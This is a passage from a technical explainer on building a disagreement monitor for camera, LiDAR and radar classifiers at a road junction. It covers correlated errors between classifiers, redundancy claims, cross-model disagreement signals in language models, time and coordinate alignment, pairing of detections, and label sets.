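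Services can also make the same error because they rely on the same equipment or data. If the camera and LiDAR services both take the time from a site clock that runs 0.2 seconds slow, a car moving at 10 metres per second will be 2 metres out of place in both records, and the positions will still match. If both use a survey that puts the road surface half a metre too low, they will overestimate every object's height by half a metre and may classify a tall car as a truck. One service can also depend on another's output. If the LiDAR service examines only the places where the camera service has detected something, it will miss any cyclist that the camera service misses.

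Fused services can also count one feed twice, as in the earlier example of three overlapping services. If the camera service makes 500 errors and a camera-and-LiDAR service repeats the wrong label on 60% of them, comparing the two raises no alarm for those 300 errors.

### Separate teams, similar mistakes

Having separate teams build the classifiers can help make their errors differ, but does not guarantee it. Duplicated hardware benefits from parts that wear out at unrelated times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this benefit does not automatically extend to design faults in software. A trained classifier is like software here because its errors come from how people built it, not from wear.

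*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

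The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 tests, when about 2 would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. Comparing that Virginia program with either Irvine program would have revealed those failures only where their wrong outputs differed.

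About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and many of these shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of any problem may be hard for everyone, or that compilers and testing remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

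The experiment was limited to one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. It also counted programs that failed on the same test, whether or not their wrong outputs were identical. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion was fairly modest: using several versions may still help, but calculations that assume their failures are independent can overstate how much.

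Language models have since made extra versions easier to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with the method again. Versions from the same language model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. The same concern applies to a second sensor classifier that a team makes by retraining the first.

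Tests of commercial AI services resemble the junction more closely, because each vendor builds its own service. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) records how services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and other vendors classified the same inputs between 2020 and 2022. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to count the inputs that three vendors' services all misclassified. The count covers eleven datasets across three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and naming the emotion on a face (a task whose validity other researchers dispute).

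The table shows five of the datasets. The last column multiplies the three error rates to give the result expected under independence.

| Dataset | Classes | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 10 | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 31 | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
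| FER+ (facial emotion) | 7 | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| WAIMAI (text sentiment) | 2 | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| SHOP (text sentiment) | 2 | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% |

On all eleven datasets, the services erred together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess tends to be larger on datasets where the services are more accurate. It was about fivefold on DIGIT and roughly 250-fold on FLUENT. The two sentiment datasets are the most informative for a monitor because they have only two classes, so when all three services are wrong, they must give the same answer. On SHOP, the best service got 7.8% of texts wrong, and both competitors were also wrong on half of those texts. A monitor that compared all three services would therefore miss half of the best service's errors.

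Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling a random sample of the faces that all three services had misclassified. This suggests that the shared errors come from something the services have in common, such as similar training data, rather than from inputs that are hard for anyone. The predictions alone cannot confirm this.

Services corrected few of these errors as they improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 of its errors on WAIMAI, none of them on texts that both competitors had also got wrong. Across all cases in which a service improved, about 10% of corrections were on inputs that both competitors had misclassified, although such inputs made up 27% of the errors available to correct. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that development removes unusual mistakes first. It is also a problem for a monitor, because such corrections reduce the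 number of alarms but leave most silent errors in place.

### Different views of the same object

Gottschalk and colleagues, who found that error correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 limited the benefit of averaging, also tested which differences between networks reduce the correlation. They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on photographs of animals and machines. Changing the architecture or the starting weights had almost no effect on the correlation. Giving each network a separate half of the training images lowered it from about 0.71 to 0.58 on letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on photographs. This also lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points on letters and 6 points on photographs.

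The networks' errors matched most closely on the images classified with the most confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its scores across the classes. For pairs of networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, the error correlation was about 1 in the eighth of images with the lowest entropy and about 0.25 in the eighth with the highest. The low-entropy group probably contains few errors, but they are especially troublesome because both networks are wrong with high confidence.

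They also tried to reduce the correlation between networks' errors during training by penalising a network for repeating its partner's mistakes. When classifying letters, a mild penalty cut the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty cut the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

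The networks' errors were less correlated when each network saw a different view. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks on 3D-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits converted into three-dimensional point clouds, and gave each network a flat projection of the digits from its own fixed angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same images of letters. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ and the projected digits were much harder to classify.

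Even so, the errors were far from independent. The five networks averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 0.1% of digits, but all five were wrong on about 3%. The projections all came from the same handwriting, and a badly formed 7 may look like a 1 from several angles. A camera, a LiDAR and a radar measure different physical quantities, so their errors may be less correlated than the networks' errors, but we can't estimate by how much from this experiment.

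The result seems to conflict with Nagao and Machida's simulations, in which different models covered more errors than different camera positions did. But their cameras were 30 centimetres apart and would have recorded nearly the same picture of a distant car, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues rotated their digits in steps of 20 degrees. A second viewpoint probably helps only if it shows something the first does not, so a camera across the junction is likely a better choice than another on the same pole.

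### The test-data argument for separate subsystems

Perception systems would also need much less testing if their subsystems made independent errors, which is one reason developers of self-driving cars build separate subsystems. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the possible reduction using the rate of German road deaths in 2019, about one per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, a self-driving car must be ten times safer than that, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. This allows perception at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres.

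To show with 95% confidence that the car meets the target, a tester must drive it about three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, without a fatal accident. Labelling one image every 10 metres would mean labelling 1.5 trillion images, which Gottschalk and colleagues estimate would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros.

Suppose the car has two subsystems, and an accident happens only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same kilometre is the product of their separate chances. Each subsystem can then fail as often as once in about 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. Testing both to that standard takes about 52 million images in total, almost 29,000 times fewer than the direct test.

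Most of the saving disappears if the failures are even slightly correlated. A correlation of 0.01 raises the number of images required from 52 million to 36.9 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations and conclude that redundancy could reduce the test data by a factor of ten at most. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, as calculated earlier.

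Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues for this approach. Its *True Redundancy* describes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and LiDAR. Each builds a complete model of the car's surroundings, unlike designs in which each sensor supplies part of a single model. The company has built development vehicles that drive on either subsystem alone. According to Mobileye, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each subsystem, whereas a system that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours for every software update. *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* adds that the company can update and revalidate one subsystem separately.

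Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, which assumes that their errors are independent. In an example from a press article reposted by MacSurfer, each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, so both should err together only about once in a billion hours. The article objects that the same situation might cause both subsystems to err.

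We can estimate how much this objection matters with the approximation p² + ρp. If each subsystem errs once in 30,000 hours and the correlation is 0.01, both err together about once in 3 million hours, or 300 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At 0.24, the correlation between the projected digits, both would err together about once in 125,000 hours. That is about a quarter as often as one subsystem errs alone, but still far more often than once in a billion hours. The digit result is not an estimate for real cars, though.

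Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability. It adds that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to make independence an axiom.

Mobileye's design still suits a disagreement monitor well, because both subsystems report on the whole scene and neither uses the other's sensors. The monitor also has an easier task than the safety case, because the operator only needs to know roughly how many errors two sources share and doesn't have to prove that the errors are independent. At the junction, where services err on 5% of objects, a few thousand labelled examples can provide that rough estimate.

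### Whether the second source must be more accurate

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about how accurate a second source needs to be. The problem is similar, because a model can be confidently wrong, with no labelled answer to check it against. The figures don't carry over to the junction, however, because two models that answer the same written question share all of their input, and neither observes a scene.

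Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and then measured how surprising a second model found the answer. Their measure is *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For an answer of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p),

where p is the probability that the second model gives each token and the sum runs over the whole answer. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one hundredth, the perplexity is 100, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

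They tested this with seven small models from five families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. They scored the signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random error above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the second model's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. The second model's perplexity was therefore the better warning of errors, although it still ranked many errors below correct answers.

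On the 13 pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points, checking whether the two models gave the same answer did about as well as perplexity, with a mean AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, comparing answers scored 0.90 and perplexity 0.62. Gorbett and Jana prefer perplexity because it takes less computation, since the second model doesn't have to write its own answer. Sensor services produce their own labels anyway, so this advantage matters less at the junction.

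The method failed on some pairs. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered with a supporting text, Mistral-7B was right on 64% of questions and Qwen-7B on 65%. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana explain that if both models have the same gap in their knowledge, the second model gives the wrong answer low perplexity.

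Shared failures may not fully explain this. Mistral's own perplexity, which doesn't involve Qwen, scored just 0.30 on the same answers. Qwen also scored only 0.47 when it checked OLMo-7B, even though Qwen was 13 points more accurate. Qwen's entropy was a much better signal on both sets of answers, at 0.77 and 0.84. Perplexity may have penalised unusual wording in correct answers, a weakness that Gorbett and Jana acknowledge elsewhere in their discussion.

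The evidence on accuracy is mixed as well. On MMLU, a more accurate checker didn't detect errors any better, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that differences in training matter more. But two pairs from the same family scored 0.84 and 0.82, above most pairs from different families. On TriviaQA with the supporting text, a more accurate checker did detect errors better. Every checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments didn't test whether a less accurate but different model would help. Gorbett and Jana also cite Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), who found that disagreement among models of similar size reveals uncertainty that repeated answers from one model do not.

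### Choosing a source for the junction

None of this evidence gives error correlations for a particular camera, LiDAR and radar, so the operator has to measure them. The operator can start by listing everything that could make two sources fail together. Each service's supplier can state which feeds the service reads, which base model and training labels it uses, and which equipment and software it depends on. The list below is an invented example for the junction.

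| Shared cause | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels copied from camera images | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three call minibuses "car" |
| Site clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | All positions are late by the same amount |
| Survey of road height | Yes | Yes | No | Tall cars become "truck" |
| Same pole | Yes | Yes | No | A parked lorry hides the same cyclist |
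| Fog | Yes | Yes | No | Both miss or confuse distant objects |

Some of these causes are easy to remove. The operator can move the LiDAR to another pole, or have somebody label a sample of radar data without using the camera labels. The remaining causes contribute to β in the beta-factor model, but the operator can't determine its value from the list alone.

The operator then needs labelled objects to measure each pair's *repeat rate*, the share of one source's errors on which the other gives the same wrong label. An overall rate can hide a much higher rate in particular conditions. Suppose the camera makes 50 of its 500 errors in fog, and the LiDAR repeats 30 of those but only 20 of the other 450. The overall repeat rate is 10%, which looks acceptable, but the rate in fog is 60%.

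Toups and colleagues compared several models that classify skin conditions and found that the models were more often all right or all wrong on images of darker skin than of lighter skin. Dermatologists showed no such difference. An average across all patients would have hidden this, so the junction's operator should calculate repeat rates separately for each class and for conditions such as darkness, rain and fog.

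Measuring how often the LiDAR repeats the camera's errors takes many labels. A random sample of 2,000 objects contains about 100 camera errors, or about 5 for each combination of five classes and four conditions. If the LiDAR repeats none of 5 errors, its true repeat rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With no repeats in 60 errors, that limit drops to about 5%. If the camera mislabels 20% of cyclists at night, the operator would need to label about 300 night-time cyclists to collect 60 errors. The sample must also include objects on which the sources agree, because all the silent errors are among them.

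The operator can use these counts to compare how each candidate would change the monitor. Suppose the camera is already in place and the budget allows one more source. On 10,000 labelled objects, the camera service makes 500 errors, the LiDAR service 300 and the radar service 800. Of the 500 objects the camera service mislabels, the LiDAR service gives the same wrong label on 150 and the correct label on 350. The radar service gives the same wrong label on 20, a different wrong label on another 20 and the correct label on 460.

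| Second source | Its own errors | Camera errors that raise an alarm | Silent errors | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 300 | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Radar | 800 | 480 | 20 | 1,240 |

The radar is the better choice for the monitor unless alarms are very disruptive, even though the LiDAR is more accurate. The radar exposes 96% of the camera's errors, compared with 70% for the LiDAR. Using the radar finds 130 more errors but raises 740 more alarms, or between five and six for each extra error. That could be reasonable if an alarm only makes the system check the object again, but not if it stops traffic.

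The operator needs a source that is right where the camera is wrong. Disagreement alone is not enough, because a service that picked one of the five classes at random would contradict about 400 of the camera's 500 errors but also about 7,600 of its 9,500 correct labels. A third source needs to be right where the first two still share errors. If the camera and radar share 20 silent errors, most of them involving cyclists in heavy rain, a source that recognizes cyclists in heavy rain would be more useful than one with a higher average accuracy.

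The choice can go out of date when a supplier changes its service. Chen and colleagues found that IBM's speech service became about 4 points more accurate on the spoken digits between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its predictions changed. An update of that size could create new shared errors even if it improves accuracy. The operator should therefore keep the labelled objects with their original sensor recordings, run each new version on them, and recount the joint errors before switching to it.

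## Making the outputs comparable

The counts so far assume that the monitor compares answers about the same object. But services report at different moments, measure positions from different places and use different lists of classes. The system therefore has to convert all reports to a common clock and coordinate frame, decide which detections belong together, and translate the labels into a shared set of classes. A mistake in any of these steps can look like a misclassification.

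Suppose the camera service reports a truck 20.0 metres ahead of the junction's reference point and 1.5 metres to the left. At the same moment, the LiDAR service reports a car 21.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the left. The two positions are √(1.2² + 0.4²) = 1.26 metres apart. If the system pairs detections less than 2 metres apart, it pairs these two and finds that their labels conflict.

### A common clock

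Sensors record at different rates, so their measurements rarely coincide. *Driving Datasets Literature Review* (2019) gives two remedies, using the measurement closest in time or interpolating between measurements. With a camera that takes 30 images per second, the closest image is at most 16.7 milliseconds from any LiDAR scan. *Ithaca365* (2022), a driving dataset with cameras running at that rate, reports an average gap of 8.9 milliseconds and a worst case of 16.6 when no images are lost. A vehicle at 20 metres per second moves about 0.33 metres in 16.6 milliseconds, which is well within a 2-metre limit.

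A clock error of 0.1 seconds would shift the same vehicle's reported position by 2 metres. That is a large error for a research vehicle. For the Waymo Open Dataset, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports an error between camera and LiDAR of −6 to 7 milliseconds with 99.7% confidence. But an operator can introduce an error of 0.1 seconds even with accurate clocks, because many spinning LiDARs take that long to complete one rotation. If the service stamps the whole scan with the time the rotation ends, the oldest points are 0.1 seconds older than their timestamp.

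*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a driving dataset with cameras, LiDAR and radar, reduces this problem by triggering each camera as the laser sweeps across the centre of its view. Transmission delays can cause a similar error. *CLIFE* (Bang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-and-LiDAR system at 12 road junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and reports a delay of about 97 milliseconds in transferring point clouds from the LiDAR. The delay doesn't affect the comparison if the sensor records the time of measurement. If the receiving computer timestamps the data on arrival instead, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second will appear almost 2 metres from its true position.

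### A common coordinate frame

Each sensor measures positions relative to itself. To convert a position p from one sensor into the junction's frame, the system calculates Rp + t, where R is a rotation that corrects for the sensor's direction and t is the sensor's location. Radar reports a distance r and an angle θ, so the system first converts these to r cos θ ahead and r sin θ to the side. A radar echo at 21.1 metres and 4 degrees left, for example, is 21.05 metres ahead and 1.47 metres left of the radar.

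A fixed camera can use the road surface to make up for the lack of distance information in its image. Bang and colleagues calculate a mapping between points on the road and pixels in the image, then use it to project the LiDAR detections into the image and compare positions there.

Wind and heat can move the mounts after installation, which makes R and t wrong. If the camera turns by 1 degree and the system still uses the old direction, an object 60 metres away appears 60 × tan 1° = 1.05 metres to one side. At 20 metres the shift is 0.35 metres. A misaligned camera therefore causes more false disagreement about distant objects, while a clock error causes more about fast objects and none about parked ones.

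The two errors can also combine. If a truck drives toward the camera at 20 metres per second from 60 metres away, a 0.1-second clock error shifts its reported position 2 metres along the road, and the 1-degree misalignment shifts it 1.05 metres across. The two reported positions are then 2.26 metres apart, so a 2-metre limit no longer pairs the reports. The monitor receives one truck that only the camera reported and another that only the LiDAR reported, although both services classified the truck correctly.

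Bang and colleagues' system can recalibrate itself by matching camera and LiDAR detections, without special targets or a lane closure. On-site calibration took about 30 minutes and left an average error of 16 pixels, well within the 100-pixel radius the system uses to pair detections.

### Pairing the detections

*Gating* means considering two detections as a possible pair only if they are closer together than a set distance, called the gate. The nuScenes benchmark applies a similar test when it compares detections with human labels, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres on the distance between their centres on the ground. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over outline overlap because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's detected and labelled outlines with no overlap. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the benchmark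 also requires the classes to match. A monitor must drop that condition, or it would never pair the camera's truck with the LiDAR's car.

A circular gate works poorly for cameras. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) explains that a camera service's position errors lie mostly along the line of sight, because depth is hard to estimate from an image. The paper assumes that these errors grow in proportion to distance, and its proposed scoring method tolerates line-of-sight errors of, for example, up to 10% of the distance, or 5 metres for an object 50 metres away.

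If the services state how uncertain their positions are, the gate can take direction into account. Suppose the difference between the camera and LiDAR positions has a standard deviation of 1.0 metre along the line of sight and 0.3 metres across it. For the truck and the car, which are almost straight ahead, the squared distance in these units is

(1.2/1.0)² + (0.4/0.3)² = 3.2.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of correct pairs score below 6.0, so the system accepts this pair. Two detections 0.4 metres apart along the line and 1.2 metres across it would also be 1.26 metres apart, but they would score 16.2, so the system would reject them.

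Several detections may fall within one gate, so the system also needs *one-to-one assignment*, which allows each detection at most one partner from each other source. Suppose a cyclist and a pedestrian are side by side, 1.5 metres apart and 60 metres from a camera that has turned by 1 degree. The camera's detection of the cyclist is now 0.45 metres from the LiDAR's detection of the pedestrian and 1.05 metres from the LiDAR's detection of the cyclist.

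A *greedy* method pairs the closest detections first, so it pairs the camera's cyclist with the LiDAR's pedestrian. The two remaining detections are 2.55 metres apart, outside the 2-metre gate, so they stay unpaired. The result is one false contradiction and two apparent misses, even though both services were correct. The *Hungarian algorithm* instead minimises the total distance over all pairs, so it chooses the correct pairing, which totals 2.10 metres, over the swapped pairing, which totals 3.00 metres. But if the camera service misses the pedestrian, the Hungarian algorithm also pairs the camera's cyclist with the LiDAR's pedestrian, because they are the closest pair.

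*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the distance between two detections when their classes or sizes differ. A penalty of 1 metre for different classes would prevent the wrong pairing here, because the cyclist and the pedestrian would count as 1.45 metres apart. Too large a penalty would hide real contradictions. Bang and colleagues match vehicles and vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists) separately, so their system can pair a truck with a car but never a car with a pedestrian. If one service misclassifies a pedestrian as a car, the system records two objects, each detected by only one sensor. This may be acceptable for tracking, but a monitor that matched detections this way would miss the most serious kind of contradiction.

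In tests on nuScenes data, Liu and colleagues' method cut duplicates from 25.0% to 0.7% of the reports in the combined list and raised the sources' agreement on attributes such as class, position and heading from 75% to 98%. Better pairing probably explains much of the change, but the method also resolves conflicts by weighted voting before it produces the list, so the 98% doesn't mean that the services themselves agreed that often. A monitor should therefore take its labels after the pairing but before the vote.

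Adding the radar makes the pairing harder. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that finding the best assignment across three or more sensors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many systems therefore work in stages. Liu and colleagues start with the LiDAR and a fused camera-and-LiDAR service, then add the radar, and finally the single-sensor camera detections. A mistake in an early stage affects all later ones. The order also matters for the gate, because a camera detection and a radar detection can each be within 2 metres of the same LiDAR detection but almost 4 metres apart.

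Poor pairing can make a monitor unreliable even when it barely affects detection. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated highway vehicles that share the positions of the objects they detect. When they raised the standard deviation of the satellite-positioning error from 0.5 to 2 metres, the share of real objects that the system detected fell by only about 2%. The number of ghost objects, which mostly come from failed pairing, rose significantly, and some appeared even with the smaller error. In a monitor, each ghost looks like an object that one source detected and another missed.

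### A common label set

The LiDAR software at the Chattanooga junctions has six fixed classes: pedestrian, car, truck, bicycle, bus and trailer. The camera service has seven, including "scooterist" and "wheelchair user". If the camera service reports a wheelchair user and the LiDAR software reports a pedestrian, each label may be the best one available in that system's set of classes.

A *label hierarchy* makes labels with different levels of detail comparable by arranging classes from broad to narrow. For example, "vehicle" could include car, truck and bus, while "vulnerable road user" could include cyclist and pedestrian. Two labels for the same object contradict each other if neither class includes the other, as with truck and car. If one class includes the other, as with vehicle and truck, the labels differ only in detail and the monitor should not raise an alarm. A radar service that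 reports only "vehicle" can therefore contradict a camera service that reports "pedestrian", but it cannot reveal that an object the camera service labels "truck" is really a car.

Merging classes is simpler but loses information. *Multi-Modality Cascaded Fusion Technology for Autonomous Driving* (2020) combines cars, trucks, buses and other vehicles into a single class called "car". With that label set, the camera's "truck" and the LiDAR's "car" no longer conflict. An operator might still merge two classes that the services define differently, such as cars and trucks when one service counts pickups as cars and the other counts them as trucks. It would be better to treat the two labels as compatible only for objects about as long as a pickup, so that the monitor still reports a conflict over a 12-metre lorry.

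### When a missing detection counts

Sometimes one source reports an object and another reports nothing. This *absence* is evidence of an error only if the second source should have detected the object. For that, the object must be within the sensor's range and field of view, the line of sight must be clear, the sensor must be working, and the service must have a class for the object.

The system can use the site survey to check range and field of view. In nuScenes, for example, the LiDAR reaches at most 70 metres and the radar up to 250, so a radar detection at 150 metres without a LiDAR detection does not indicate a fault. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a system that pairs detections from different sensors only if their fields of view overlap.

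Objects can block a sensor's view at one moment and not the next. In one case at the Chattanooga junction, a large truck hid a pedestrian from the camera while the LiDAR kept tracking them. To allow for this, a monitor can draw a line from each sensor to the reported object and check whether another detected object is in the way. But this check depends on the services' own detections. If the camera service reports a truck that isn't there, the monitor may wrongly conclude that the truck blocked the LiDAR's view of a pedestrian the LiDAR service missed.

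Even in plain view, a service misses some objects, and how often it does so decides how much an absence means. Suppose 95% of the camera service's reports refer to real objects, and the LiDAR service never reports an object where there is none. Let m be the share of real objects reported by the camera service that the LiDAR service misses. When the LiDAR service reports nothing, the chance that the camera service's object is real is

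0.95m / (0.95m + 0.05).

If a parked lorry completely blocks the LiDAR's view, m is 1 and the chance stays at 95%, so the absence of a LiDAR detection adds no information. As m gets smaller, that absence becomes stronger evidence that the camera service has reported something that isn't there.

### How often camera and LiDAR detections differ

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often cameras miss objects that LiDAR detects, and vice versa. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on about 0.4 million labelled objects from three driving datasets, nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. They then grouped the objects by whether both detectors, only the camera detector, only the LiDAR detector or neither had found them.

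The table gives their results for the 187,544 objects from nuScenes. We can calculate the last two columns from the others. The second-to-last column is m from the formula above, and the last is the same quantity with the sensors swapped.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | LiDAR misses, of objects the camera found | Camera misses, of objects the LiDAR found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
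| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 19% | 37% |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 6% | 34% |
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 9% | 27% |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 33% | 42% |
| Bicycle | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 40% | 46% |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 36% | 32% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 13% | 16% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 20% | 33% |
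| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 20% | 47% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 17% | 50% |

The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Small objects return few laser points, so the LiDAR detector misses them more often. A missing LiDAR detection is therefore much stronger evidence against a reported truck than against a reported bicycle. With the values of m from the table, it lowers the chance that the object is real from 95% to about 53% for a truck and about 88% for a bicycle.

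Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres. Cao and colleagues attribute this to LiDAR points already being sparse at that distance, while the image still has enough detail to show small objects. The peak is slight (11.3%, against 10.4% for closer objects), and they could test it only on nuScenes. The difference between classes is better supported because it appears in all three datasets. Camera-only detections accounted for 13.7% of pedestrians and 5.3% of cars in nuScenes, 11.2% and 3.8% in KITTI, and 14.8% and 5.1% in Waymo.

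The percentages depend on the detectors. When Cao and colleagues used the weakest of their three camera detectors, the camera-only share fell to 6.4% for pedestrians and 2.6% for cars. Pedestrians still had the higher share, but an operator who copied the original percentages would expect about twice as many camera-only detections as that detector produces.

The results also depend on how they matched detections to objects. They counted an object as found if the detected and labelled outlines, viewed from above, shared more than 30% of their combined area. A pedestrian with an outline 0.6 metres square fails this test if the detected position is off by about 0.32 metres, while a truck 10 metres long passes with an error of more than 5 metres along its length. The camera detector may therefore have found some of the objects in the LiDAR-only column but placed them slightly wrong. The camera-only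 shares may also be too low, because Caesar and colleagues labelled only objects with at least one LiDAR or radar point, so nuScenes leaves out objects that only a camera could detect.

The study also counts only missed objects. An operator needs to know how often a detector reports something that isn't there, and how often two detectors give the same object different classes. No comparison of these two detectors could reveal the objects in the "neither" column, which include more than half of all objects beyond 50 metres.

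### A table of expected disagreement

The operator needs to know which disagreements are usual before a monitor can detect unusual ones. Suppose the junction's records show that the LiDAR service normally misses 6% of the trucks and 30% of the pedestrians that the camera service reports. One day the camera service reports 200 of each, and the LiDAR service misses 30 of each. That is two and a half times the expected 12 trucks, but half the expected 60 pedestrians. The total of 60 misses is below the expected 72, so an operator who watched only the total would not notice the problem with the trucks.

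The table should combine class and distance, because the two interact. When a car was less than 30 metres away and had at least 50 LiDAR points on it, both of Cao and colleagues' detectors found it 89% of the time. When a pedestrian or a cone had fewer than five points, the most likely result was that only the camera detector found it. The system at the junction can also use the number of points, by counting them where the camera service reports an object. If there are 200 points and the LiDAR service reports nothing, it has probably missed something.

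Detection rates can also depend on direction. In nuScenes, the LiDAR's average detection rate was 7 percentage points higher than the cameras' in front of the vehicle and 20 points higher behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect the gap is larger behind the vehicle because the rear camera's lens covers 110 degrees instead of 70, which spreads its pixels over a wider view. A junction has fixed sensors, so its operator could divide the table by lane and crossing as well as by distance. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, so the operator would have to add rows for rain and darkness from local data.

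For contradictions, the operator can count each combination of labels, such as camera "truck" with LiDAR "car", at each distance. The monitor can collect these counts during normal operation without ground-truth labels. But if the camera is misaligned when the counting starts, the monitor will treat the resulting false disagreements as normal. The operator should therefore check the clocks and the alignment first, and compare a sample of the label pairs with the original recordings.

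## Scoring disagreement and setting the alarm threshold

Once the operator knows which contradictions are usual, the monitor also needs a score for how strongly the sources disagree about an object and a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

The simplest score is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. It needs only the labels, but it scores a disagreement the same whether the two services slightly favor their chosen classes or are each 99% confident in them.

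### Scores from votes and probabilities

With more than two sources, the monitor can measure how evenly the votes split. *Vote entropy* is

−Σ (v/k) log₂(v/k),

where k is the number of sources, v is the number that chose a given class, and the sum runs over the chosen classes. The result is in bits. A unanimous vote scores 0, five votes split 4 to 1 score 0.72, and a 3 to 2 split scores 0.97. If the two dissenters also disagree with each other, the score is 1.37. With only two sources, vote entropy is always 0 or 1, so it adds nothing to a comparison of labels.

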